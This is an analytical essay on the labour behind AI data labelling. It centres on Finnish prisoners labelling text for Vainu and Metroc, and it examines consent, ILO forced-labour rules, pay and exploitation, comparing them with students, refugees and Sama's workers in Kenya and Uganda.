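At least one school seems to have kept threatening to withhold diplomas. In 2022 the search company Baidu set up a labelling centre with a vocational school in Jiuquan, in the poor province of Gansu, and received 30 million yuan from the city. A student then complained on the mayor's online message board that the school was forcing more than 160 students to label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu told Zhou and Chen that it had not known about this and that it urged its suppliers to respect workers' dignity. The complaint is a single anonymous post, but it fits what students elsewhere described.

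### Refugees and Venezuelans

The host country's law matters a great deal for refugees. The Syrian team in Lebanon that Al Hammada led cannot legally do this work, so its members cannot openly look for a better employer. In Bulgaria, people with refugee status may take ordinary jobs. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied a company in Sofia that gives image labelling work to refugees from the Middle East. Refugees there who speak no Bulgarian may still find few other jobs, but they can sign a contract and go to court over it.

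Venezuelans turned to data labelling when their economy collapsed. *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (Hao and Hernández, 2022) describes Oskarina Fuentes, who signed up with the labelling platform Appen as a side job while she was a student hoping to work in the oil industry. Then prices soared, the career she had planned on disappeared, and labelling became her main income. She continued labelling after moving to Colombia, where a chronic illness keeps her mostly at home.

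*Millions of Workers Are Training AI Models for Pennies* (Rowe, 2023, Wired) reports that Fuentes earned about $280 in a month when she had a full week's tasks every week, close to the Colombian minimum wage of $285. Such months were rare. The platform offers tasks at unpredictable hours, and whoever is quickest gets them, so she has to arrange her days around work that may not come. The arrangement lets her turn down a task or close her account. She is legally about as free as a crowd worker in a rich country, but she has much less to fall back on.

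Her story also shows that moving abroad does not necessarily end this kind of dependence. Migrants can keep a platform account more easily than an engineering career, and those who are ill or have no local contacts may need the account even more than before.

### Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda

Sama, an American company with centres in East Africa, helped pioneer impact sourcing, which means hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work to reduce poverty. Its employees work in offices under contract, unlike Fuentes and the refugees in Lebanon. The company has said that it helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

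Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) tested that picture in *The Poverty of Ethical AI* through fieldwork at three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda, followed by online interviews. Workers described low wages, insecure jobs, strict discipline over the pace of work, and harassment of women. The researchers argue that competing on price will put any labelling company under pressure to spend less on its workers, whatever its founders intended, unless unions, campaigners or regulators push back. They do not think Sama's managers are unusually bad.

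Interviews like these can show that a problem exists, but not how many of the thousands of people who have worked for Sama experienced it. They also don't show what those people would have been doing otherwise, and the company's claim about poverty depends on that comparison. The insecure contracts are probably the most important finding on captivity. If a labeller's contract ends soon and a manager decides whether to renew it, the labeller can easily quit but risks losing the job by complaining.

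### Violent and sexual material

The best-known case of harm to labellers also comes from Sama. From November 2021, OpenAI sent its Nairobi office tens of thousands of passages, many describing sexual abuse, murder, torture or self-harm. The labellers sorted them by type, and OpenAI used the results to build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for Time magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* and found that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

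Sama disputed much of this. It said labellers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits and supervisors. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while the company said it was 70. All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them, and that counselling was rare and did not help. Sama replied that they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. Sama ended the work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and announced a year later that it would stop all work with sensitive content.

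Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is. The largest set of diagnoses comes from a related job, content moderation. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a doctor at a Nairobi hospital had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Kenya. They were suing over the work, so they are not a random sample. They removed posts rather than labelling training data, but they spent their days looking at the same sort of material as the labellers, so it would be surprising if no labellers were harmed in the same way.

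Students have done such work too. From April to June 2020, a team of mostly young women from vocational schools worked at a labelling company in Zhejiang province, screening hate speech, bloody pictures and nude photographs to train a moderation system for the Chinese technology company NetEase. Their former manager told Zhou and Chen that after a day of this work "you just wanted to wash out your eyes". This case is in some ways worse than Sama's, because some of the students may have been under 18 and refusing could have cost them a diploma. No one seems to have vetted the material for them the way prison officials did in Finland.

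### The groups on the five tests

Only the prisoners and the students are captive by the tests of whether workers can refuse the work, leave, change employer, live without the work and complain safely. The refugees, the Venezuelans and Sama's labellers are dependent workers. The American prisoners are hard to classify as a single group. FamilySearch's indexing is formally voluntary, but Howard notes that American law requires almost all prisoners to do some work, and that they lack the protection against retaliation that most other workers have.

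| | Refuse? | Leave? | Change employer? | Live without it? | Complain safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American prisoner indexing records | Usually, though some other work may be compulsory | The task, but not the prison | No | Yes, where it is unpaid | Doubtful |
| Chinese student on a placement | On paper, through a parent | Only by risking the diploma | Seldom | Without the wage perhaps, without the diploma no | Doubtful |
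| Syrian refugee in Lebanon | In law yes, in practice seldom | Yes, at the cost of the income | Hardly | Often not | No |
| Venezuelan on a labelling platform | Yes, task by task | Yes, at the cost of the income | Yes, to another platform | Often not | Uncertain |
| Sama labeller in Kenya or Uganda | The job yes, a distressing project perhaps not | Yes, at the cost of the income | In law yes, if there is other work | Often not | Risky on a short contract |

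## Can people in these positions consent to the work?

Consent to prison work involves the freedom to refuse all work, to refuse a particular job, and to find out what the job is for, and a prisoner may have only some of these freedoms. It is fairly clear that Finnish prisoners can turn down labelling in favour of something else. They are less free to do nothing, and at least one of Metroc's labellers was unsure what her answers were for.

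### Refusing all work

Finland's Imprisonment Act, in the English translation on Finlex, the state's database of laws, requires prisoners to take part in activities that the prison organises or approves. These can be work, education or other programmes that build skills, so a prisoner who studies meets the duty without working. EuroPris' *Information on the enforcement of sentences in Finland* (2018), a guide for prisoners, describes the duty in the same way. The Act exempts people whose health, age or ability to function prevents them from taking part.

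About half of all Finnish prisoners work and a quarter are in education or training, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Work and studies*. The remaining quarter or so may include people who are in rehabilitation programmes, have an exemption or are waiting for a place, so the figure does not show how many refuse.

Prisoners face consequences for refusing to take part. Those who take part regularly earn two weekdays off a month. Those who miss too many days by refusing get neither the days off nor the activity allowance, though every prisoner gets a separate expense allowance. In an open prison, where inmates move around more freely, staff can send someone who refuses the activities in their sentence plan to a closed prison.

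Labellers in closed prisons may hope to move to an open one. The Act allows this if the move furthers the prisoner's sentence plan and the prisoner suits the activities there. A record of refusing every activity would presumably make a move less likely. No published account of the two labelling projects mentions staff punishing a prisoner for refusing, but the accounts come mostly from people who organised the work or from prisoners who accepted it.

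The duty to take part seems likely to remain. A draft bill from March 2026, the Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av fängelselagen* (2026), would amend many parts of the Act from early 2027, but the duty would not change, and refusal would still be a reason for transfer to a closed prison.

### Refusing the labelling

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein studied Vainu's project. Their abstract in Kaun and colleagues describes labelling as one of several "freely chosen tasks" and the closed prison as a place of "unequal power relations and extreme control". Both descriptions can be true, because a prisoner can choose freely from a list of tasks that somebody else has drawn up.

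Under the Act, officials decide which activity a prisoner joins. They must consider the sentence plan, order and security in the prison, and the safety of society. The prisoner's own preference is not on that list, although it may well influence the sentence plan.

The choice also depends on what else is available. Finnish prisons offer building work, woodwork, metalwork, vehicle repair, property maintenance and packing, as well as courses from basic schooling upwards. But they gave Metroc's work mainly to prisoners for whom they had nothing else suitable. If these prisoners turn down labelling, they may have to study alone or do nothing. The prisoner who used the name Robin preferred physical work but labelled anyway. The prisoners most likely to be offered labelling are probably also the least free to refuse it.

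### Knowing what the work is for

A prisoner who labelled data for the Metroc project told Wired, for a 2023 article, that she was unsure of its purpose. This is surprising because Metroc had agreed to teach labellers about the building industry before they started. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland says prisoners could also take the University of Helsinki's online AI courses. She may have forgotten the explanation, or the course may have explained construction without saying what Metroc sells. It is impossible to tell from one remark which happened, or how many other labellers were unsure.

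This kind of ignorance is normal in prison work and in much other work. People who pack screws seldom know where the screws will end up, and few would say that this invalidates their agreement to pack them. The same seems true of labelling building permits. Few prisoners would probably refuse the task if they learned that it improves a search engine for construction projects.

The purpose matters much more when a labeller might object to it. Lucy, the Chinese student whose school sent her to a labelling centre, tagged children in surveillance footage. Someone who thinks such footage is for traffic safety has not agreed to help build a system that tracks people across a city. A labeller should at least hear who will use the model and for what, and whether the company may reuse the labels for something else. Explaining this would take a few minutes and cost almost nothing, so a prison has little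 excuse for not doing it.

### What counts as forced labour

The main legal test comes from the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (No. 29), which Finland has ratified. The convention defines forced labour as work that is exacted from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not volunteered to do. The ILO's *Eradication of forced labour* (2007) explains in detail how the committee of experts that monitors states' application of the convention interprets it. Under that interpretation, the penalty need not be criminal, and the loss of a privilege is enough.

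The convention makes an exception for prisoners. A state may compel them to work if it meets all of these conditions:

1. A court has convicted the prisoner.
2. A public authority supervises and controls the work.
3. Nobody hires the prisoner out to a private person, company or association, or places the prisoner at their disposal.

*Labouring behind bars* (Jarman and Heard, 2023) attributes the ban on hiring out prisoners to abuses of the time. Governments in many countries supplied prisoners to private factories, farms and plantations. In the segregated American South, white juries convicted Black workers of vagrancy or of failing to pay an alleged debt, and conviction rates sometimes depended on employers' demand for cheap labour. The delegates who wrote the convention rejected even an amendment that would have let private contractors use prisoners on public works.

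A private company can still use prison labour lawfully if the prisoners volunteer, because voluntary work is not forced labour and so needs no exception. The committee accepts this but is wary, calling prison labour "captive labour in the full sense of the term" because prisoners can work only on terms the prison sets. It therefore asks for formal written consent, and no prisoner may face the loss of a right or privilege for refusing.

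A prisoner's signature is weak evidence of consent, so the committee also looks at whether the conditions are close to those of free employment, including pay, social security, and health and safety. It can give some weight to other benefits, such as skills the prisoner could use after release or an offer to continue the same work outside.

### Does Metroc's project pass?

On most points the answer is reasonably clear.

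| What the committee looks for | Metroc's project |
|---|---|
| Conviction by a court | Yes for sentenced prisoners; anyone awaiting trial could only volunteer |
| Control by a public authority | Yes, prison staff supervise the work |
| No hiring out to a company | Doubtful |
| Written consent | No published account mentions any |
| No penalty for refusing | Probably none for choosing another activity |
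| Same safety protection as free workers | Yes, the Imprisonment Act applies the general safety laws |
| Other conditions close to free employment | No, chiefly because of the pay |

It is harder to say whether Finland hires its prisoners out. The ILO describes an old "special contract system" in which the state runs the prison and selects the prisoners, while the contractor supplies tools and materials, pays by the day or by the piece, and owns everything the prisoners make. Vainu's pilot looked much like this. The company paid by the task, and the prison service chose the labellers and, according to The Verge Today, decided how much of the money the labellers got. Metroc also supplies the workstations and the texts.

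The committee has found that Germany breaches the convention by making prisoners work in workshops that companies run inside state prisons, even though the prison keeps authority over the prisoners throughout. The committee also considers it irrelevant whether the company has a contract with the prisoners, and whether the company pays the state or the state pays the company.

Finland could argue that its case differs from the special contract system, in which the company's own agents entered the prison and directed the work. Finnish prison staff supervise the labelling themselves, so on this view Metroc buys finished labels from the prison much as a shop might buy chairs from a prison workshop. But Metroc also designs the application that presents each question to the prisoner, which is a good part of a foreman's job. The delegates of 1930 could not have considered whether a company can direct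 work through software, and no ILO body appears to have ruled on it since.

Jarman and Heard would probably reject the comparison with chairs. They read the convention as forbidding any compulsory prison work that involves a private body, including work on goods for the open market. If they are right, Finland cannot rely on the exception for prisoners, and the project is lawful only if the labellers are volunteers.

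The best evidence that Finnish prisoners volunteer for this work is that they can study instead. The committee does not regard compulsory education as forced labour, so a prisoner with a real offer of a course can avoid work entirely. Without such an offer, Finland has a weaker case that the work is voluntary. The committee has said of countries that oblige all their citizens to work that freedom to choose the type of work is not enough. By the same logic, a prisoner who has to choose between labelling and laundry has not volunteered for either. Of two prisoners doing the same labelling, one could therefore be a volunteer and the other not, if only one of them could have joined a course.

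The project may fail the committee's test on low pay alone. Jarman and Heard say the committee requires both free consent and conditions close to those of free employment, and on that reading the project fails. The committee's own wording in 2007 is a little less strict. The committee called such conditions the most reliable sign that work is voluntary and asked the authorities to weigh all the factors together, which leaves some room for a project that pays little but offers a real alternative.

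Labelling for Metroc is probably not forced labour for a prisoner who could have studied or done other suitable work without being worse off. But the prison service has not published evidence that prisoners had this choice, such as a consent form or figures on how many people declined. The committee's guidance is not legally binding and is addressed to governments, so Metroc would face no penalty under the convention itself.

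An existing arrangement in Finnish law comes much closer to passing. Prisoners can get permission to do what the Act calls civilian work, an ordinary job outside the prison, and their wages and other terms must not differ materially from what is usual in that job. But staff must trust the prisoner outside the walls, so the arrangement would be of little use to most people in a closed ward.

Some governments think the committee's test is too strict. Canada told the ILO that the test would rule out almost any prison work involving a company, including work that helps prisoners. The committee answered that such work raises no problem if prisoners consent freely and the conditions are close to normal. This answer is reasonable in principle but less helpful to a prison whose only interested company would leave if it had to pay normal wages.

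### European and United Nations prison rules

The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Finland, is more permissive than the ILO's treaty. It allows any work that forms part of ordinary detention and has no separate condition about private companies. A Finnish prisoner would probably struggle to win a forced labour case at the European Court of Human Rights.

The European Prison Rules and the United Nations' equivalent, the Nelson Mandela Rules, provide more detailed guidance. Neither is binding, but the European court refers to the European rules in its judgments. According to Jarman and Heard's summary, under both sets of rules states may require prisoners to work, though never as a punishment, and prisoners should be able to choose their work where possible. Companies may provide the work as long as the prisoners' interests do not come second to profit. The Finnish projects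 seem to respect this, since the prison service kept them small and judged them largely by how they benefited prisoners.

Under the European rules, prisoners also should not lose money by choosing education over work. This protects consent as well as education, because a prisoner who is short of money cannot easily turn down paid work for an unpaid course. Finland pays the activity allowance for both study and work. The amount depends on how regularly prisoners take part and how far they meet the goals in their sentence plans.

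Both sets of rules also contain a version of the normality principle that guides Finnish prisons. Jarman and Heard point out that, in practice, prisons reserve the most normal conditions for prisoners who behave well. This pressures prisoners even if nobody threatens them. Someone in a closed ward who hopes to move to an open prison may agree to labelling mainly to look cooperative, and the official who offers the work may never know that.

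### Compulsion in American prisons

The pressure is much more open in the United States. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime (Harris, Legg and Bomber, 2026, *On Working Behind Bars*). The country has not ratified the Forced Labour Convention, and its government told the ILO that the main obstacle was concern that the treaty could limit private companies' use of prison labour.

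*Captive Labor*, a June 2022 report by the American Civil Liberties Union and a human rights clinic at the University of Chicago, estimates that 65% of American prisoners, or about 800,000 people, work. Of the prison workers surveyed, 76% said they face punishment if they decline to work or are unable to. The punishments include solitary confinement, loss of family visits and denial of a shorter sentence. If those surveyed are typical, roughly 600,000 prison workers face such punishment.

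The figure covers prison work in general, and nobody has asked the same question of prisoners who label data or index records. That figure still affects how to interpret their choices. According to the report, prison workers have no control over which job they get. Even where a prisoner can volunteer for a computer task, the alternative may be a harder job with the same punishment for refusing. An American prisoner's agreement to label data is therefore weaker evidence of willingness than a Finnish prisoner's, since the Finn could have asked to study instead.

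### Does confinement make consent worthless?

Many people's first reaction to prison labelling is that prisoners can't truly consent to anything, and they have good reason to be suspicious. The people who ask for a prisoner's agreement also control visits, transfers and much of daily life, so the prisoner may say yes only out of prudence.

Taken literally, though, the argument that confinement voids consent would also apply when prisoners agree to medical treatment, college courses and interviews with researchers. Someone else would have to decide these things for them, and they would have even less control over their lives than they do now. The ILO's committee avoids this conclusion by asking for better evidence that a prisoner has consented than it would for a free worker, which seems the right approach.

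The useful evidence is what happened to prisoners who declined labelling. The consent of those who accepted is fairly credible if the others went on to a course or a workshop and suffered no setback, but less so if they spent the time locked in their cells. One American prisoner who took up indexing said that he would have done anything to get out of his cell. His agreement was genuine in the sense that he wanted the job, but he wanted it more to escape the cell than for the work itself. Jarman and Heard think that the committee's test should exclude people who work only to get out of their cells.

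The law's stricter rule for private companies is harder to justify from the prisoner's point of view. Jarman and Heard call it a double standard that a state may exploit prisoners' labour for the public good but not for private profit. A Finnish prison could order someone to wash its sheets without breaching the convention, but it needs that person's consent before they can label data on a laptop from Metroc, even though they may well find the laundry worse.

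The distinction makes more sense as a protection against corruption. A company that profits from prisoners has a reason to want more of them, as the history of the American South shows. But a project with 12 workstations is very unlikely to affect how Finnish courts sentence people. If compulsion is what troubles us about Metroc's project, we should be at least as troubled by compulsory work for the prison itself.

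### Would a ban leave prisoners worse off?

Defenders of prison labelling can argue that taking an option away from people who have few doesn't help them. The idea dates back at least to 1932, when an ILO memorandum called for recognition of prisoners' right to work because useful work maintains their ability to work and gives them a beneficial distraction. Finland offers some support for this view, since Robin and the woman whom officials liked to mention both seem to have benefited from labelling, and a ban would have taken that away without giving them anything in return.

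This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker defence of the present terms, because labelling with written consent and better pay would be better for the prisoner than labelling without them. It also depends on taking the prisoner's other options as given, but the state that offers the labelling also decides how many places there are on courses and in workshops, and almost any job can look like a benefit in a prison that offers nothing else.

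Supporters might answer that stricter terms would drive companies away. They could be right, since both Finnish companies turned to prisons partly because Finnish speakers are expensive to hire elsewhere. But Vainu does not seem to have left because of price, and nobody has tested how much more a company would pay or what other safeguards it would accept.

An extra option can also do harm if it displaces a better one. Supervisors who spend their mornings on labelling can't teach during that time, and a prison that has found a cheap activity for difficult cases has less reason to look for a better one. There is no evidence that this happened in Finland, but it would be worth checking before any prison expanded the work.

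### Could the rules for medical research serve as a model?

Medical research has faced the same problem, with higher stakes. In the United States, federal rules known as Subpart C limit research with prisoners that the health department funds or carries out. A review board that includes a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners must approve each study. The risks must be ones that free volunteers would accept. Researchers must select participants fairly and explain the study in language they understand. Parole boards must not take participation into account, and each prisoner must know this beforehand.

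These rules do not cover labelling for a company, because it is not research on the labeller, but several of them would be easy to apply to it. A panel that includes a former prisoner could review the tasks before a project begins, and would be more likely than an official to ask whether labellers know what the work is for. The prison could also tell people in writing that declining will not count against them.

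The rule on parole would be harder to copy in Finland, where the prison service offers labelling as rehabilitation and wants rehabilitation to count as progress in a prisoner's sentence plan. If taking part counts in a prisoner's favour, declining may count against them by comparison. A reasonable compromise would be to give the same credit for any approved activity, so that nobody gains by choosing labelling over a course.

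Subpart C also conflicts with the ILO's approach to pay. Under the research rules, the benefits of taking part must not be so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. The ILO's committee treats pay close to normal wages as a sign that the work is voluntary. The committee would therefore look favourably on a labelling job at full Finnish wages, but a research board might worry that hardly anyone in a closed ward could turn it down.

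The conflict mostly disappears once we consider the risks of the work. High pay is a worry in medical trials because it may tempt people to accept an injury they would otherwise avoid. Reading building notices injures nobody, so good pay for it doesn't raise that worry. Sorting descriptions of sexual abuse does, because high pay could draw prisoners into work that harms them, in a place where they may be unable to get away from its effects. The research rules are the better guide for such material, and a prison would do best to refuse it.

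Subpart C also mostly limits research on prisoners to studies of imprisonment itself, problems that particularly affect prisoners, or treatments likely to improve the participants' health or well-being. A similar rule for labelling would exclude nearly all commercial projects, including Metroc's, unless the benefits to prisoners were well established. That seems too strict for harmless work, since Finnish prisoners already pack screws and no one has to show that the work benefits them.

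### Students and refugees

Chinese students on compulsory placements face a clearer threat than Finnish prisoners do. The ILO does not treat compulsory vocational training as forced labour, but it recognises that training often includes practical work and can be hard to distinguish from forced labour. Deciding whether a scheme really is training means looking at the whole of it. Lucy's four months of labelling probably taught her little of the computer science she was studying. Since the loss of a privilege can count as a penalty, her school's threat to withhold diplomas very probably does too.

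The ILO's committee notes that countries generally ban work likely to harm the health, safety or morals of anyone under 18, and that neither the young person nor the parents can validly consent to it. If any of the students who screened nude and bloody pictures in Zhejiang were under 18, their consent would not have been valid. China's current rules let parents reject a placement, but this would not solve the problem, because the parents' consent would not be valid either. China ratified the convention only in 2022, after most of the documented placements.

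Nobody threatens the Syrian labellers in Lebanon with a penalty. The committee says that the need to earn a living makes work forced only when it combines with something for which the state or employer is responsible. It gives the example of West Germany in the 1980s, where asylum seekers normally could not take jobs but had to do "socially useful work" to keep their welfare payments. Lebanon also keeps refugees out of most jobs, but it does not assign them to labelling or make their aid depend on it. Their work is therefore probably not forced labour under the convention, even though the team member who said she could not refuse a new project had less practical freedom than many prisoners in Finland.

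A school can make a student's consent meaningful by no longer making the diploma depend on the work. Better consent forms would do little for a Syrian labeller in Lebanon, who already knows what she is agreeing to and agrees because she needs the money. She could refuse a bad project if Lebanon let her take other jobs. A ban on buying labels from refugees would take away her income without opening those jobs to her.

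## What do the workers get in pay and in skills?

A prisoner who labels data in a Finnish closed prison gets €4.62 a day. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein give this amount for Vainu's project in their chapter of Pink, Berg and colleagues' *Everyday Automation* (2022), and the prisoner known as Robin told Min that the pay for Metroc's project was the same. Wired's story, which The Jet Newspaper reposted, put the pay at €1.54 ($1.67) an hour for three-hour shifts, which also comes to €4.62. An earlier abstract by Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein, in Kaun and colleagues, gives €4.26, almost certainly because two digits were swapped.

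The hourly rate is a little misleading, because the prison pays the activity allowance by the day. A prisoner who labels for two hours earns €2.31 an hour, and one who labels for five earns €0.92. Every prisoner also gets an expense allowance of €1.60 a day, under a government decree on Finlex. Someone who labelled on 21 days in a month would earn about €97 from labelling, and have about €145 with the expense allowance included.

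Accounts differ on whether labelling pays better than other prison jobs. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that it earned the higher of two allowance levels, slightly more than packing. But Pia Puolakka of the Finnish prison service told Min that labellers got "exactly the same" as prisoners doing any other work. Robin's pay started at €3 a day and later rose to €4.62, which suggests that in Metroc's project the level depended more on the prisoner's record than on the task. The practice may also have changed between the two projects.

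### What the company pays the prison

According to *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor* (Chen, 2019), Vainu had an annual contract based on the number of tasks and paid the prison service roughly what the same task would have cost on Mechanical Turk. The prison service then paid the prisoners their usual allowance.

The service based the price per task on its estimate of how fast prisoners would work. If it wanted €6 for an hour of work and expected 20 tasks an hour, it would charge €0.30 a task. It would then collect €9 an hour if prisoners finished 30 tasks and €3 if they finished 10. The prisoner would get €4.62 for the day in either case. Prisoners therefore gain nothing by working faster, but they also don't lose money, as crowd workers often do, when the work is slow or the client is unhappy with it.

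The amount Vainu pays the prisons is not public, but the rate it offered on Mechanical Turk is a fair guide. In late 2020, Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein found Vainu offering $0.36 (about €0.30) there for marking the organisations, people, places and job titles in one business news article. At that rate, about 15 articles would cover one prisoner's daily allowance.

The prison service probably didn't keep a large profit. If a prisoner took five minutes per article, a three-hour shift would earn the service about €11 (36 articles at €0.30 each). Three prisoners in a room would earn it about €32, and €14 of that would go to their allowances. The remaining €18 would not pay one supervisor for three hours at a typical Finnish wage. The public may well have been subsidising the labels, although supervision is not purely a cost of labelling, since the service would have to supervise these prisoners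 during any other activity too.

The accounts of the Prison and Probation Service of Finland may not settle the question either. Finland's National Audit Office (VTV) noted in *Tilintarkastus 2025 Rikosseuraamuslaitos* (2026) that the service does not track working time well enough, so its figures on how far its paid activities cover their costs rest partly on estimates. What Metroc pays is also unknown. The service announced only that Metroc would outsource the work to it and that prisoners would get the usual allowance.

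### Crowd workers and Finnish employees

The prisoner's pay is close to what crowd workers earn. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) covered 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the American federal minimum wage. The median is so low partly because it includes time spent looking for tasks and doing work that clients then rejected. It is eight years old and only a rough guide to what platforms pay now. Just Tech's *Data work and its layers of invisibility* also puts the pay of data workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa at under $2 an hour.

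Vainu paid better than that median if its labellers were reasonably quick. At $0.36 an article, a labeller who took five minutes per article would earn $4.32 an hour, and one who took ten would earn $2.16. But Sarah T. Roberts, who studies information workers at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Chen that matching Mechanical Turk is a low standard because its wages are extremely low.

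Prisoners in Finland's open prisons who do what the law calls open prison work earn €4.70 or €5.00 an hour, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Open prison work and other activities*. Three hours at the lower rate comes to €14.10, about three times a labeller's allowance, though open prison wages are taxable.

Finland has no statutory minimum wage, and collective agreements set the lowest pay in each industry. The median full-time employee has earned more than €3,000 a month (roughly €19 an hour) since before Vainu's pilot began.

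| | Pay per hour | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller in a Finnish closed prison | €1.54 | Assumes a three-hour day |
| Median worker on Mechanical Turk, 2018 | About $2 | Counts unpaid time between tasks |
| Worker in a Finnish open prison | €4.70 or €5.00 | Taxable |
| Median full-time employee in Finland | About €19 | Before tax; must pay for food and housing |

### The defence of the allowance

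Puolakka defended the pay to Min on two grounds. The first is that labellers get the same as other prisoners. Equal pay avoids resentment between prisoners who get the computer work and those who don't, and it keeps companies from luring prisoners away from courses. But it shows only that labelling pays no worse than other prison work in Finland, such as packing screws, and all of that work could be underpaid.

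Her second reason is that prisoners "don't have to pay for their living or food". Under a decree in Oikeusministeriö's *Valtioneuvoston asetus vankeudesta annetun valtioneuvoston asetuksen 35 §:n muuttamisesta* (2022), prisoners who cook for themselves get €8.35 a day for four meals if the prison does not supply the ingredients. Adding this rough value for the food to the allowance gives €12.97 for a three-hour shift, or €4.32 an hour.

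Because the prison provides food and lodging, a prisoner can spend or save the whole €4.62, while a crowd worker has to cover rent and food out of $2 an hour. But prisoners get food and lodging whether they label or not, so these shouldn't count as part of what labelling pays. Free lodging also can't explain why a prisoner in an open prison earns three times as much, since open prisons house their inmates too.

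There is also no obvious reason why Metroc or Vainu should benefit from the prisoners' free meals. The meals explain why a prisoner can manage on very little, but the taxpayer provides them. Vainu paid about the Mechanical Turk price, but too few people on Mechanical Turk read Finnish to do the work, so the real alternative was to hire someone in Finland. Even an employee on half the median wage, working through 12 articles an hour, would have cost about €0.80 an article, compared with about €0.30 at the Mechanical Turk price.

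The companies might reply that they would never have bought labels at €0.80. This may well be true of Vainu, which according to Chen had a single trainee tagging Finnish text before it turned to the prisons. In that case, nobody lost work because of the low price, but the company still got labels that it could not have bought at that price elsewhere.

### A German test for prison pay

In a ruling on 20 June 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a way to judge prison pay without comparing it to wages outside. The case came from two prisoners, one in Bavaria and one in North Rhine-Westphalia. Prisoners in these states earned between €1.37 and €2.30 an hour, so a Finnish labeller's €1.54 would have been near the bottom of that range.

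German states tie prison pay to a national reference wage based on average earnings. At the time, both states paid 9% of it. The court held that their laws were unconstitutional but did not say what percentage would be enough. It reasoned that prisoners have a constitutional right to a prison system that prepares them for life after release. If a state relies on work for this purpose, the work must bring enough reward, in money or in other forms, to convince prisoners that regular work is worthwhile.

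The court then asked whether each state had a coherent plan. A state has to set out in law what the pay is for and how important it is compared with other parts of rehabilitation. If it expects prisoners to pay off debts, support their children or compensate victims out of their earnings, the pay has to make this realistic. The state must also use research to keep checking whether the plan works. Neither state met these requirements, and the court gave them until the end of June 2025 to write new laws.

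Bavaria and several other states responded by raising the rate from 9% to 15%. In 2025 the reference wage was €44,940 a year, and the law divides the yearly amount by 250 to get a daily rate:

0.15 × €44,940 / 250 = €26.96

This is for a full eight-hour day at the standard grade. Three hours would pay about €10, more than twice what the Finnish labeller gets. Even at the old 9% rate, they would have paid about €6.

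The ruling has no force in Finland, but its questions apply there quite well. Finland could give a decent answer to the first. It pays the same kind of allowance for work and study, so it can say that the allowance rewards taking part in anything useful and was never meant as a wage.

The amount is harder to defend. A prisoner who owed a victim €5,000 and put all €97 a month towards it would need more than four years to pay it off, with nothing left for a family. A Finnish labeller can hardly learn from this that honest work pays. Finland would probably also fail the court's research requirement, at least for labelling, because the service has published no measurement of how the work affects prisoners after release.

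### Can a deal that helps both sides be exploitative?

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein describe Vainu's project as a "win–win" and argue against treating it simply as exploitation. The company got its labels, and the prisoners got some money and something to do. Both were probably better off than they would have been without it.

A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. Suppose a driver's car breaks down in a snowstorm, and the only tow truck for miles charges ten times the normal price. The driver gladly pays because she would otherwise spend the night in the cold. Most people would still say the tow-truck owner took advantage of her. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), calls this mutually advantageous exploitation. He thinks the unfairness lies in how the two sides divide the gain, and he judges it by comparing the actual price with the price in a competitive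 market, where neither side could exploit the other's lack of alternatives.

On the same rough figures as before, a company would pay about €28.50 for a three-hour shift of 36 articles if it hired a Finnish employee at half the median wage. Through the prison it would pay about €11, saving about €17.50. The prisoner gets €4.62, about a sixth of the employee's pay. A prisoner paid the outside rate would still have about €20 before tax if the prison charged her €8.35 for the day's food. These are estimates, and a slow reader would finish fewer articles, but the prisoner's share would be small even if the figures were quite far off.

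Wertheimer also discusses the main objection to this view, which is that Metroc has no duty to give prisoners any work, so it seems odd to blame it for giving them something rather than nothing. The objection has some force against a small company that could easily have stayed away. But people often take on duties by choosing to deal with someone. Someone who chooses to employ a cleaner, for example, has to pay her properly, even though they had no duty to employ her.

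The objection is much weaker when applied to the state, which cannot simply end its dealings with the prisoner. The state confines her, decides what else she can do in prison, sets her allowance and agrees the price of the work with the company. If the labelling is exploitative, the state is more to blame than Vainu or Metroc, because it could raise the allowance even if the company paid no more.

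McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages*, which uses the Finnish prisoners as an example of data labellers, criticises AI firms and calls on them to address their exploitative practices. This is fair for much of the industry. In Finland, though, a company could double its payment and prisoners would still earn no more unless the prison service changed its rules.

The state's best defence of the low pay is that prisoners get more than money from the work. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that the low pay and poor prospects of labelling matter little when the aim is "healing and readjusting to society". That is a good answer if labelling does help prisoners heal and readjust, but otherwise they get little besides the €4.62 a day.

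### What prisoners learn from labelling

Reading is the most plausible of the skills that prison staff say labelling develops, since many prisoners in closed wards seldom read for three hours at a time. The routine may also help. Robin told Min that the work was boring but gave everyday life some rhythm. For someone whose days had little structure, this could matter more than any computer skill.

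The most concrete sign of learning comes from the women's prison in Hämeenlinna. Sanne Varjo, a senior instructor there, said in a press release from the Prison and Probation Service of Finland that the labelling had inspired some prisoners to take a basic AI course run by the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor. The release does not include the number who took or finished the course. They may well have learned more from the course than from the labelling, but they might never have started it without the labelling.

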